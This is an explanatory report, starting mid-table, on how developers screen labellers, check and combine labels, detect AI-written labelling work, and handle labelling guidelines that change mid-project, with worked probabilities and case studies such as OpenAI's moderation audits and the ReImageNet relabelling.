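| 50 items, pass mark 40 | 8% | 58% | 99% |
| 100 items, pass mark 80 | 2% | 56% | Over 99% |
| 20 items, pass mark 16, up to three attempts | 56% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 100 items, pass mark 80, up to three attempts | 5% | 91% | Over 99% |

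Raising the pass mark from 16 to 17 keeps out more weak candidates but also turns away 13% of the strong ones. A longer test lets in fewer weak candidates and turns away fewer strong ones. It is only slightly better at judging people whose true ability is right at the pass mark, but mistakes about them matter less.

Retakes undo much of the benefit of testing. If each attempt at the 20-item test uses new items and the candidate does not improve in between, someone who is right 70% of the time has a better than even chance of passing within three attempts and a 66% chance within four. If the items stay the same, candidates can learn the answers. However, a higher score after further training may reflect real improvement.

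The mix of applicants also matters. If 100 people apply, 20 of them strong labellers who are right 90% of the time and 80 of them weak ones who are right 70% of the time, about 19 from each group would pass the 20-item test, so half the new team would be weak. If they were allowed three attempts, about 45 weak labellers and all 20 strong ones would pass. With the 100-item test, the strong labellers and one or two weak ones would pass.

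At two minutes an item, 100 items take more than three hours, which is a lot to ask of people who may not get the job. The developer can instead give everybody 20 items first, and the other 80 only to those who pass. In the example, about 38 people would go on to the second part, which roughly halves the total testing, but the developer would lose the 4% of strong candidates who fail the first part.

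The choice of test items can matter more than their number. If violating comments are as rare as in the first section's example, a candidate who marks everything "fine" will usually pass a test of 20 random comments. The test therefore needs enough examples of the rare label and a separate score for each label. It also needs some borderline items, since weak and strong labellers may do equally well on easy ones.

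Mistakes in the reference labels are another danger, because they can make good candidates fail for answering correctly. If two of the 20 reference labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, a candidate who is right 90% of the time will usually disagree with both, and their chance of passing falls from 96% to about 77%.

### Agreement with the researchers as an entry test

Three of the four InstructGPT screening criteria depended on the researchers' own judgements. A common objection is that such screening builds the researchers' views into the model. If a candidate flags a joke about a religious festival that none of the researchers found offensive, the candidate loses a mark, and the project may lose the only person who would have noticed similar jokes. The remaining labellers will agree with the researchers more often, which can look like proof that the researchers were right.

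The usual reply is that a developer with a fixed standard needs people who can apply it. If a platform's rules allow jokes about religion, a labeller who keeps removing them is enforcing a different rule. A labeller who disagrees with the rule should say so when the instructions are discussed, because a change to the instructions would apply to every item.

Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that other labellers shared their screened labellers' preferences. Unscreened labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened labellers did. The team also split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

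The drop is small, but all these people came from the same two sources. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a degree and 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The experiment therefore can't show whether people from very different backgrounds would have agreed.

Both arguments have merit, but for different test items. Agreement with the reference label is a fair requirement when the written instructions determine the answer. Otherwise, the researchers' answer is just another opinion, and it would be a mistake to fail a candidate for disagreeing with it. A developer could include a few items that the instructions don't settle and ask candidates to explain their answers, but leave those items out of the score.

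Labellers are difficult to test on preference comparisons because most items may be matters of taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring whether labellers are consistent with themselves, instead of comparing them with an expert. This avoids rewarding people for sharing the researchers' tastes, but people often change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

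Suppose people have a settled preference on each pair but express it only 80% of the time, because of distraction or indecision. Two judgements by the same person will then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the figure in the experiment. If this person takes a 20-item test whose reference labels all match their settled preferences, they will agree with 80% of the labels on average, and with a pass mark of 16 they will fail 37% of the time. The experiment was small, so 80% is only a rough figure. Still, a developer who wants to test candidates on preferences should choose pairs with a clear difference in quality and set a modest pass mark.

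### How background changes the labels

A study of fiction suggests how much labellers' backgrounds can matter. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked two groups to compare short passages in the style of well-known authors. Each pair had one passage by a trained writer and one by an AI model, and the readers didn't know which was which. The groups were 28 people from creative writing programmes (MFAs) and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online.

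Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which here are the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means a preference for the human passage. The percentages in the table, which follow from the ratios, show roughly how often each group chose the AI passage.

| Comparison | Trained writers | General readers |
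|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, AI working from a prompt | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Match with the author's style, AI working from a prompt | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Writing quality, AI trained on the author's books | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Match with the author's style, AI trained on the author's books | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the models worked only from a prompt, the writers and the general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. Training a reward model on the writers' choices would have steered the AI away from its usual style, while using the general readers' choices would have reinforced it. The researchers link the writers' dislike of that style partly to clichés, which general readers seemed to mind less.

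The writers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did on the quality of the prompted passages, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. One general reader's choice is therefore a very poor guide to what the next will choose, even though hundreds of choices together show a clear preference. A developer who wants general readers' views needs many people per item, but a few trained writers may be enough to represent trained writers.

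One weakness of the comparison is that the trained writers had also written the human passages. They never judged their own, but they may have favoured the style that writing programmes teach. The models also date from 2024, and the gap between the groups depended on the model. The gap narrowed after the models were trained on the authors' books, and both groups then preferred the AI's writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found no significant difference between experts and lay readers at that stage, but it had only 90 comparisons from each group for each question. A pool of labellers that suited one model may therefore need reassessing when the model improves.

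A labeller's native language can matter for simpler tasks. Beck mentions a project in which 48% of the people labelling English tweets for hate speech lived in Venezuela. Sarcasm and slang are easy to miss in a second language. In a US experiment by Beck and others, non-native speakers marked significantly fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did. In another study Beck cites, which used Wikipedia comments, models trained on native speakers' labels caught more personal attacks.

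The evidence on other characteristics is less consistent. Beck reports that some studies found clear differences between men and women in labelling toxic text, while others found almost none. In one study, conservative labellers were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to flag racist language. It is uncertain whether any of these effects will appear in a new task.

Developers can easily justify and test a requirement such as fluency, but they may not be allowed to select people by age or ethnicity, as Ouyang and colleagues found. They can still recruit through several channels, offer labellers a voluntary survey, and store an anonymous identifier with every label. Jha could compare crowdworkers with experts because MultiPref records which group each label came from. HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from NVIDIA, provides only combined scores, so its users can't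 make the same comparison.

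## Checking labels and combining judgements

An entry test measures how well somebody labels when they apply. Months later they may be tired, working from an old draft of the instructions, or using a chatbot to label the items. Developers therefore keep checking labels during production, mostly with hidden test items, double labelling, reviewers and audits.

### Four checks and what they miss

A hidden test item looks like ordinary work, but the developer already has a reference label for it. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, list the usual responses to a poor score: retrain the labeller, send the batch back, or take the labeller off the project. Of the research publications they examined that involved human labelling, only 9% mentioned hidden test items.

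A labeller's score on one day's test items is as unreliable as a very short entry test. If one comment in 20 is a test item, a labeller who gets through 200 comments a day sees only ten, so it makes sense to add up the results over several weeks. Test items need an undisputed answer, so they tend to be easier than the borderline comments where most mistakes happen. Labellers who share a chat room may also learn to recognise them.

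Double labelling needs no reference labels. Two people label the same comment separately, and the developer reviews the comments on which they differ. Suppose there are only two possible labels, each person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then differ on 32% of comments. On another 4% they will agree on the wrong label, so the developer won't review those comments.

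Somebody then has to settle the differences, which Krause and colleagues' eye specialists did well by discussion. Discussion can also go badly. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers for Google, for a Guardian report reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater described "consensus meetings" in which the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. This is a single account, but the risk is plausible when the two people differ in status or are short of time. A team can reduce it by storing both original answers, asking each person which rule they relied on, and letting a third person decide if they still disagree.

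Approving a label takes less time than choosing one, so a reviewer costs less than a second labeller. But a reviewer who sees the first label may simply accept it. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, while relabelling four well-known image collections. They compared the answers of people who saw an outlined object with a suggested class to those of people who saw no suggestion. For kitchen objects in one collection, the suggestion raised the share of people choosing that class by 16.8 percentage points. For street scenes in another, it had no such effect. Suggestions seem to matter most where objects are hard to tell apart, which is also where reviewers are most needed. Having reviewers label a small share of items without seeing the first label would show how much it sways them.

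Reviewers can also overlook missing labels. Missing objects were the most common error in all four collections, far ahead of wrong classes. The relabelled version of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, had 40% more objects than the original. Many of the additions were tiny, or belonged to crowds that the original labellers had deliberately outlined as a group. But even the larger missing objects that nearly everyone recognised came to 7.3% of the original total. A reviewer who only checks each existing outline can approve them all without noticing an unmarked bicycle. In a project on abusive comments, the equivalent mistake is to review only the comments that somebody flagged.

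An audit is a second look at a sample of finished labels by someone whose judgement counts as the reference. If the sample is random, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) / n)

where e is the share of labels found wrong and n is the number inspected. With an error rate of 5%, inspecting 200 labels gives a margin of 3 percentage points, and inspecting 500 gives a margin of 1.9. Klie and colleagues found that half of the samples in their survey had 200 items or fewer, and they recommend at least 500.

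The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relations between the people and organisations named in a text, inspected 300 labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. A later check of the whole dataset put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this to argue for larger samples, but the margin of error for 300 labels is below 3 percentage points, so sampling error explains little of the gap. It seems more likely that the two groups of inspectors had different standards for what counted as a wrong label, which a larger sample would not fix.

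### OpenAI's audit of rare categories

Random audits work poorly when the label that matters is rare. When OpenAI built its moderation system in 2022, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful threats in 0.017%. A random audit of 500 of these prompts would usually contain no self-harm.

Accuracy, the share of labels that match the auditor's, has the same weakness as percentage agreement. In 100,000 prompts with 40 cases of self-harm, a labeller who marks everything "fine" is 99.96% accurate. The team replaced random sampling and accuracy with the following procedure, which it repeated for each category:

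1. Pick 10 items at random from those that labellers marked as undesired. These reveal false alarms.
2. Pick 10 items at random from those to which the current model gives a probability above 50% of being undesired. These help to reveal violations that labellers missed.
3. Have an internal auditor label all 20.
4. Treat the auditor's labels as correct and calculate the labellers' F1 score.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the labellers flagged:

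F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the auditor agrees with nine of the ten self-harm labels in the first group. In the second group, the auditor finds eight cases of self-harm and no false alarms. The labellers had flagged five of those eight. Across both groups, they flagged 15 items and were right about 14, so precision is 93%. They caught 14 of the auditor's 17 cases, so recall is 82%, and F1 is 0.875. A labeller who marked everything "fine" would catch none of the 17 and have an F1 of 0.

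Each category has its own score, so a manager can see when labellers are having trouble with, say, self-harm and retrain them on that category alone. With eight categories, an audit takes at most 160 judgements.

The score is rough, though. If the labellers in the example had missed one more case, F1 would have fallen to 0.84, so a small drop from one audit to the next means little. Half the sample is items that somebody had flagged, so the score doesn't describe ordinary traffic. The sample also can't include self-harm cases that the labellers marked "fine" and the model scored below 50%. To look for those, a team could add random items or items containing words the model handles badly.

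### Using two models to find suspect labels

Markov and colleagues also searched for mistakes in labels they had already accepted:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Train a separate model on each half.
3. Have each model score the half it wasn't trained on.
4. Flag every item where the model's answer differs from the stored label.
5. Audit a random portion of the flagged items. If more than 30% prove to be mislabelled, label all the flagged items again.

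The split is necessary because a model can memorise the labels it was trained on, including the wrong ones. A model that wasn't trained on a comment can only predict its label from similar comments, so its prediction is more likely to differ from a mistaken label.

The 30% rule keeps the cost of corrections down. If 30% of the flagged labels are wrong, the team pays for about three new labels for each mistake it corrects, compared with 20 if it relabelled random items from a dataset with 5% errors. But when labellers have misread a rule in the same way throughout the data, both models will learn the misreading and flag none of the resulting errors.

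More recent evidence suggests that automatic methods miss many real errors. Penquitt and colleagues used their relabelled images to test three specialised error finders and a simple method, which listed objects that a model had detected but nobody had labelled, starting with the model's most confident detections. The simple method did best on all four collections, but on COCO it found only 51% of the errors, and only 38% of the items it flagged were real errors. The specialised methods had got better results in earlier tests, which mostly used errors that researchers had planted. The study concerns objects in photographs, so the figures may not carry over to text. They do suggest that a team should keep some human audits even when its error finder finds nothing.

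### Majority votes

The checks so far look for bad labels. Another approach is to collect several labels for each item and combine them, so that individual mistakes matter less. How many labels to buy depends on the budget, but a calculation can show how much extra votes can help.

Suppose a comment is either "violating" or "fine", and each labeller is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

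P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%. The general formula for an odd number n of labellers adds up the chances of every possible winning majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k = (n + 1)/2 to n

| Each labeller is right | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
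| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 70% of the time | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| 80% of the time | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 90% of the time | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The first row matters for hard items. A labeller who is right 80% of the time overall may be right on only 40% of sarcastic comments, and extra votes on those comments make the result worse.

Combining votes quickly becomes less useful when labellers share mistakes. Suppose every labeller is still right 80% of the time, but all of them misunderstand the slang in 10% of comments. On the rest, each is right about 89% of the time. Three votes now give the right answer on 86.9% of all comments, compared with 89.6% if mistakes were independent, and five votes on 89.0%, compared with 94.2%. No number of votes can raise the figure above 90%. If the labellers shared all their mistakes, the majority would be right 80% of the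 time, the same as one person working alone. Someone who understands the slang would improve the labels more than a sixth or seventh vote from the same group.

### Weighting labellers by their mistakes

A majority vote treats all labellers as equally reliable, which they rarely are. A method that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 estimates how each person tends to go wrong and weighs their votes accordingly. It needs no reference labels. Take three labellers, A, B and C, who have each labelled the same 100 comments:

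| A | B | C | Comments | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | Violating | Violating | 6 | Violating |
| Violating | Violating | Fine | 6 | Violating |
| Violating | Fine | Violating | 6 | Violating |
| Violating | Fine | Fine | 4 | Fine |
| Fine | Fine | Fine | 78 | Fine |

The interesting comments are the four that only A flagged. They could be false alarms by A or violations that B and C missed.

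**Step 1: start from the majority.** For the moment, 18 comments count as violating and 82 as fine.

**Step 2 is to make an error table for each labeller.** A flagged all 18 violating comments, but also 4 of the 82 fine ones. B and C each flagged 12 of the 18 and none of the fine ones, so they seem to miss a third of violations but never raise a false alarm.

**Step 3: work out the probability of each label again.** For the four doubtful comments, multiply the share of comments with a given label by the chance that each labeller would answer as they did:

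- If violating: 0.18 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.02
- If fine: 0.82 × 4/82 × 1 × 1 = 0.04

The probability that such a comment is violating is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.04), or 33%. The other 96 comments keep their majority label.

**Step 4 repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities.** Each doubtful comment now counts as one-third violating and two-thirds fine, which makes A look slightly more reliable and B and C slightly less. The probability that each doubtful comment is violating rises to 51% in the second round, 62% in the third and 70% in the fourth, and keeps climbing towards 100%. The method eventually overrules the majority on all four comments.

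The result makes sense given the final error tables. If there are 22 violations, B and C each missed 10 of them, or 45%. If their misses were independent, they would have about 4.5 in common, which is close to the four violations that only A flagged.

However, the method relies on the labellers making their mistakes independently. Suppose B and C still flag 12 comments each, but now the same 12, perhaps because one trainer taught them both the same wrong rule. A again flags those 12 and ten more. The method accepts the majority label, estimates that B and C miss nothing, and counts A's ten extra flags as false alarms. If A was right about those ten comments, the method has marked down the only labeller who understood the rule. In either case, an expert could check whether A was right by reading a few of the comments that only A flagged.

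The error tables also need many labels from each person and enough items that several people have labelled, so they are of little use when hundreds of people have each labelled five items. Klie and colleagues found only two publications that used Dawid and Skene's method to settle labels, whereas 34% of the labelling projects in their survey used majority votes. They think researchers should use weighted methods more, but also call majority voting a strong baseline. One team in their survey got better results from plain votes than from a weighted method. Dawid and Skene's method seems most worthwhile for a stable team whose members label many of the same items and differ in how strict they are.

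### Labellers who hand in AI-written work

If three labellers get their label for a comment from the same chatbot, their three votes amount to one judgement. Their agreement will look excellent, and neither a majority vote nor Dawid and Skene's method will detect the problem.

In September 2026 Cox reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using AI. One contractor called using AI the surest way to lose the job quickly, and another, who admitted to it, said they had "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts prohibit using AI and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

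To spot AI use, reviewers on these projects look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and work that arrives very quickly. They must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on a single clue. They may not use detection software such as GPTZero, which the rules describe as unreliable. They also may not use any AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. The ban on detectors is well founded. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and concluded that nobody can yet reliably separate genuine short answers from AI-assisted ones.

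Cox's sources gave no rate, and the closest measurements come from surveys on open marketplaces. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected people of using AI if they both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. One version of the survey blocked pasting, so for that version they relied on other signs.

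| Marketplace and version | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, pasting blocked | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The gap between the marketplaces is large, even though both groups had approval rates above 98% on earlier work. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* supports the lower figure. Its keystroke records, also from mid-2025, suggest that about 9% of 928 people on Prolific submitted text they had not written themselves, despite measures to deter them. Survey takers have no long-term contract to lose, so the rate among a vendor's labellers could be quite different.

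Blocking paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but didn't produce good data. In that group, 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies, and 13.7% sent no keystroke records, probably because they had disabled the script. The polite request on Prolific may have worked, but the difference between four people in 50 and none could easily be chance.

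Unusually fast work is a doubtful sign of AI use. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use, and nearly two-thirds of the 44 named unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that speed gives AI users away.

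Hidden test items catch some people who use chatbots, but others score well on them. In the drone survey, 67% of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the rest. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice ones at random. In the 928-person study, the suspected cheats did better than honest participants, by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Labellers can pass a test of knowledge by using a chatbot that answers correctly, so a developer who wants human judgements needs evidence of how people worked as well as what they answered. Keystroke records provide some of this evidence, as long as labellers know about the recording and agree to it.

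The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how common cheating is. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the people who use AI and wrongly suspect 5% of those who don't. Among 1,000 labellers of whom 8% use AI, they will accuse 64 users and 46 honest people, so about four accusations in ten will be wrong. If 80% use AI, only about one in 65 will be wrong. A vendor with a mostly honest workforce therefore has more reason to talk to suspects before dismissing them. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 17 had rejected work because of it and 17 had blocked workers, based on signals that Velutharambath and colleagues regard as unreliable.

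### Errors that begin before the labeller

Many bad labels come from honest people who had no good way to produce better ones. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes in Europe about data for driver assistance and self-driving cars. The specialists included carmakers' suppliers and people who organise labelling. From more than 50 hours of interviews, the researchers identified 18 types of error, which they sorted into three groups.

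| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing rare cases; unbalanced selection of data; unsynchronised sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; badly drawn box; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; systematic bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between labellers; ambiguous instructions; labellers not knowing the purpose; faulty hand-offs; too little review and record-keeping; no common standards; labels that don't line up across sensors |

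Several of these are causes of error rather than errors themselves. An ambiguous instruction, for example, can lead to a wrong label, and it overlaps with insufficient guidance. The researchers also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, so the list reflects how often people mentioned a problem and can't show which errors are most common in the data. Four practitioners who checked the list found it useful for tracing the cause of a fault, which is probably its best use.

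The interviews show that a carmaker's requirements can pass through several companies and reach the labellers incomplete or altered. One specialist said the guidelines never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so labellers marked different ones. Another complained of 140-page instructions. A third had used a set of categories from the United States that didn't include trams, so even careful labellers would label a tram wrongly.

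Chatbot projects have similar problems. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Of these, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and more than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. The union is campaigning for these workers and the sample is small, but the raters in Bansal's report gave similar accounts. One had her time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15, and another said the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. In December 2024, Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and instead rate the parts they understood and add a note.

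### Why rejecting everyone who disagrees can backfire

A simple rule, such as removing anyone who scores below 80% on hidden test items, can remove the wrong people. Suppose the developer of the threat filter had begun production with the first draft of the instructions, which didn't cover wishes that somebody would get hurt. Of 50 test items, 10 contain such wishes, and the developer has marked those 10 "violating". A careful labeller who follows the instructions literally marks them "fine" and gets 38 of the other 40 right, for a score of 76%. A careless labeller gets 40 of the 50 right, for a score of 80%, so the developer removes the careful labeller and keeps the careless one.

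Agreement then rises because the people who read the rule the other way are gone. But the instructions still don't cover wishes, so new recruits will disagree about them in the same way.

Sorting the mistakes by item before judging any labeller avoids most of this. When many labellers miss the same test item, the fault probably lies in the instructions or the reference label, and the team should leave the item out of everyone's score until it has resolved the problem. If a labeller's mistakes are scattered over items that colleagues get right, the labeller is probably at fault. In the example, 10 of the careful labeller's 12 mistakes concern wishes, which a manager would see within minutes of sorting them. Klie and colleagues also advise finding out why labellers disagree before filtering anything out, and they prefer improving the guidelines to discarding the disputed items.

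They also recommend paying people for finished work even after removing them from a project, unless there is compelling evidence of serious fraud. This can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* had to disregard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, mostly because they were inattentive, but paid them all, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Withholding payment would have saved money, but any honest worker among the 23 would have gone unpaid because of a screening mistake. A short paid trial at the start would have limited the loss without that risk.

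## Changing the standard while labelling is under way

A pilot can reveal many of the gaps in a set of instructions, but it covers few items, and the developer may want something different by the time production has begun. Suppose a team has 50,000 labels for a filter that detects threatening comments. The instructions covered only threats to people, but the team now decides that threats to property should count too. Some of the finished labels are now out of date even though the labellers followed the instructions, and the team has to decide what to do about them.

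### Why standards change

Labellers often meet cases that nobody foresaw. In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) draw on 19 interviews about data for self-driving cars, apparently the same ones that produced their list of error types. They found that teams frequently revised their rules after labelling exposed gaps. For example, some instructions left unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

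A developer hears about such cases only if labellers report them. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023), who spent 160 hours observing two labelling centres in India, describe a labeller who couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game. Her colleagues weren't sure either, and one advised her to skip the task because management would lecture them if their accuracy dropped.

Product policy changes too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the usual reasons for editing the company's published rules: public feedback, problems staff notice during development, new policies and new products. In October 2025 the company extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. Under the new text, a chatbot should acknowledge a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. If a labeller had earlier preferred a warm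 answer that played along with a user's delusion, training on that comparison would now teach the model to break the new rule.

Better models can make a rule unnecessary. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI writes that its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning, and in August 2026 it removed guidance for models that predate this kind of reasoning. Comparisons made under the earlier guidance may still favour answers that follow it.

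### Learning what you want by judging

People also change their standards as they judge. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In its study, nine people who had built products on language models assessed outputs from GPT-3.5, which had picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and used a tool to build automatic checks that matched their marks. They had to judge outputs to work out the criteria they needed for judging them.

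Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Another had to work out whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained it only as a hashtag.

Some of these changes are more welcome than others. The question about Nike exposed a gap in the rule. Relaxing the rule about proper nouns may have been sensible, but it may also have lowered the standard to what the model could manage. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found drift, and raises the question of how much people's standards change and how much they are reacting to the particular outputs they see. Some concerns became less prominent after people had seen outputs,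 perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention.

If a developer relaxes a rule because the current model keeps breaking it, labellers will mark the fault as acceptable. The developer can test the new rule by applying it to answers from a different model. If the rule seems sensible only for the answers that prompted it, the developer should probably keep the old one.

*Who Validates the Validators?* argues that more time wouldn't settle people's criteria, because the criteria depend on the outputs and new models produce new kinds of output. That is plausible, but participants had 40 minutes at most, so the study couldn't test it. People still change their criteria when they use newer tools. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), someone scoring medical cases had a criterion for blood loss and added one for age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child.

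Drift matters most among the people who set the standard. Labellers are supposed to apply somebody else's rule, but the researcher who wrote the rule may start using a different one while writing reference labels. Labellers who follow the written rule will then seem to be getting worse. People can also hide a change of mind by trying to stay consistent. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier marks. It would help to let researchers and reviewers record "I followed the rule but think it's wrong".

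### How often standards change

Google's guidelines for search raters are the best public record of a large labelling standard in use. Google says more than 10,000 people use them to judge whether planned changes to its search engine improve results. Google uses the ratings to test the search engine rather than to train a chatbot, but the organisational problem is much the same.

Reports from Search Engine Roundtable and Search Engine Land's *Change log*, which both track Google Search, show at least 12 revisions between July 2018 and September 2025. The gaps between revisions ranged from three months to a year and averaged about eight months.

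The revisions varied greatly in size. In October 2020 the guidelines grew from 168 to 175 pages, and comparison software used by Search Engine Roundtable (2020) counted 281 replacements and 233 insertions. The September 2025 revision added one page, updated some definitions, added examples and fixed typing errors, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). The number of revisions is therefore a poor measure of how many old ratings would come out differently.

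OpenAI has sometimes revised the Model Spec more often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025, and another on 18 August 2026. The gaps between them were about six weeks, seven weeks and eight months. There may have been other updates, since OpenAI had already said it wouldn't write a blog post about every one.

These dates don't show how often the labellers' instructions changed. OpenAI says the Model Spec is mainly for people who want to understand or debate its models' behaviour, and that it doesn't include every internal policy distinction. The Spec usually describes how the company hopes its models will behave within three months, and training may lag behind it. Labellers could therefore receive a new rule before or after it is published.

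Very little is public about how companies revise their internal labelling instructions. No major AI developer appears to publish a dated history of the instructions for its chatbot labellers. Google kept its search guidelines confidential until repeated leaks led it to publish them, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

Accounts from inside labelling projects, including the Google rater's complaint about fast-changing guidelines, suggest that changes are routine. They don't show how often changes happen, so any figure for the typical chatbot project would be a guess. In 2022, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues attended regular meetings at which managers passed on clients' new instructions and priorities, but the researchers didn't count the changes.

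### ReImageNet

A team that plans to finish its guidelines before labelling starts may still have to keep changing them, as happened in a project to correct ImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use to test models. Each image originally had one label from a list of 1,000 classes. Many researchers still use those labels, which date from 2012.

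The team recruited and trained seven people aged between 16 and 50. None were experts in the classes as a whole, though some knew a lot about dogs, cars or geology. The researchers report that two of their assumptions were wrong. They had expected that their already published analysis of ImageNet's faults would let them write reliable guidelines in advance, and that trained labellers who could ask questions would then produce reliable labels.

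The researchers divided the classes into 97 groups of related ones, so that a labeller could concentrate on, say, terriers. Before labelling any group, the labeller looked through its images and wrote a working definition of each class in a shared table. This revealed that the "tiger cat" class contained tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers, and that a class meant for ears of grain contained mostly maize. The labellers and researchers settled the difficult definitions together in a group chat.

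Labelling still raised questions that the definitions didn't answer, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team introduced tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects that people can identify only by reading text in the picture. Another tag let labellers draw a single box around five or more objects of the same class.

The largest change was to which objects should be labelled. The researchers had first asked for every visible object. Labellers then zoomed in and found things only a few dozen pixels wide, such as a sock on somebody in the background, which they could recognise only from the context. The labels came to depend on how closely each person looked, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first glance.

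The researchers found many of these problems through questions in the group chat or through control sets. A control set was a group of images, usually from two or three classes, that they gave to several labellers without saying it was a check. Comparing the answers showed which labellers needed feedback and which cases the guidelines did not cover.

Because the rules had changed partway through, the team began a second pass in which labellers checked finished images against the final guidelines. They added objects they had missed, applied tags that hadn't existed when they first labelled an image, and returned to boxes they had marked "not sure". The second pass was still under way at publication, but Volkov and colleagues expected only minor changes.

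They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. This figure seems to include the 3.8% of images that contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. They also found that 33.3% of images needed more than one label.

That last figure depends heavily on the standard. Four earlier projects put the share of images with several labels between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues say their figure is higher because of their original policy of labelling everything, so it partly reflects a rule they later abandoned.

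The new labels also changed AI models' scores. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while the accuracy of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose by only 0.05 points. Some of the increase comes from more generous scoring, since a model now gets credit for naming any of the valid classes in an image.

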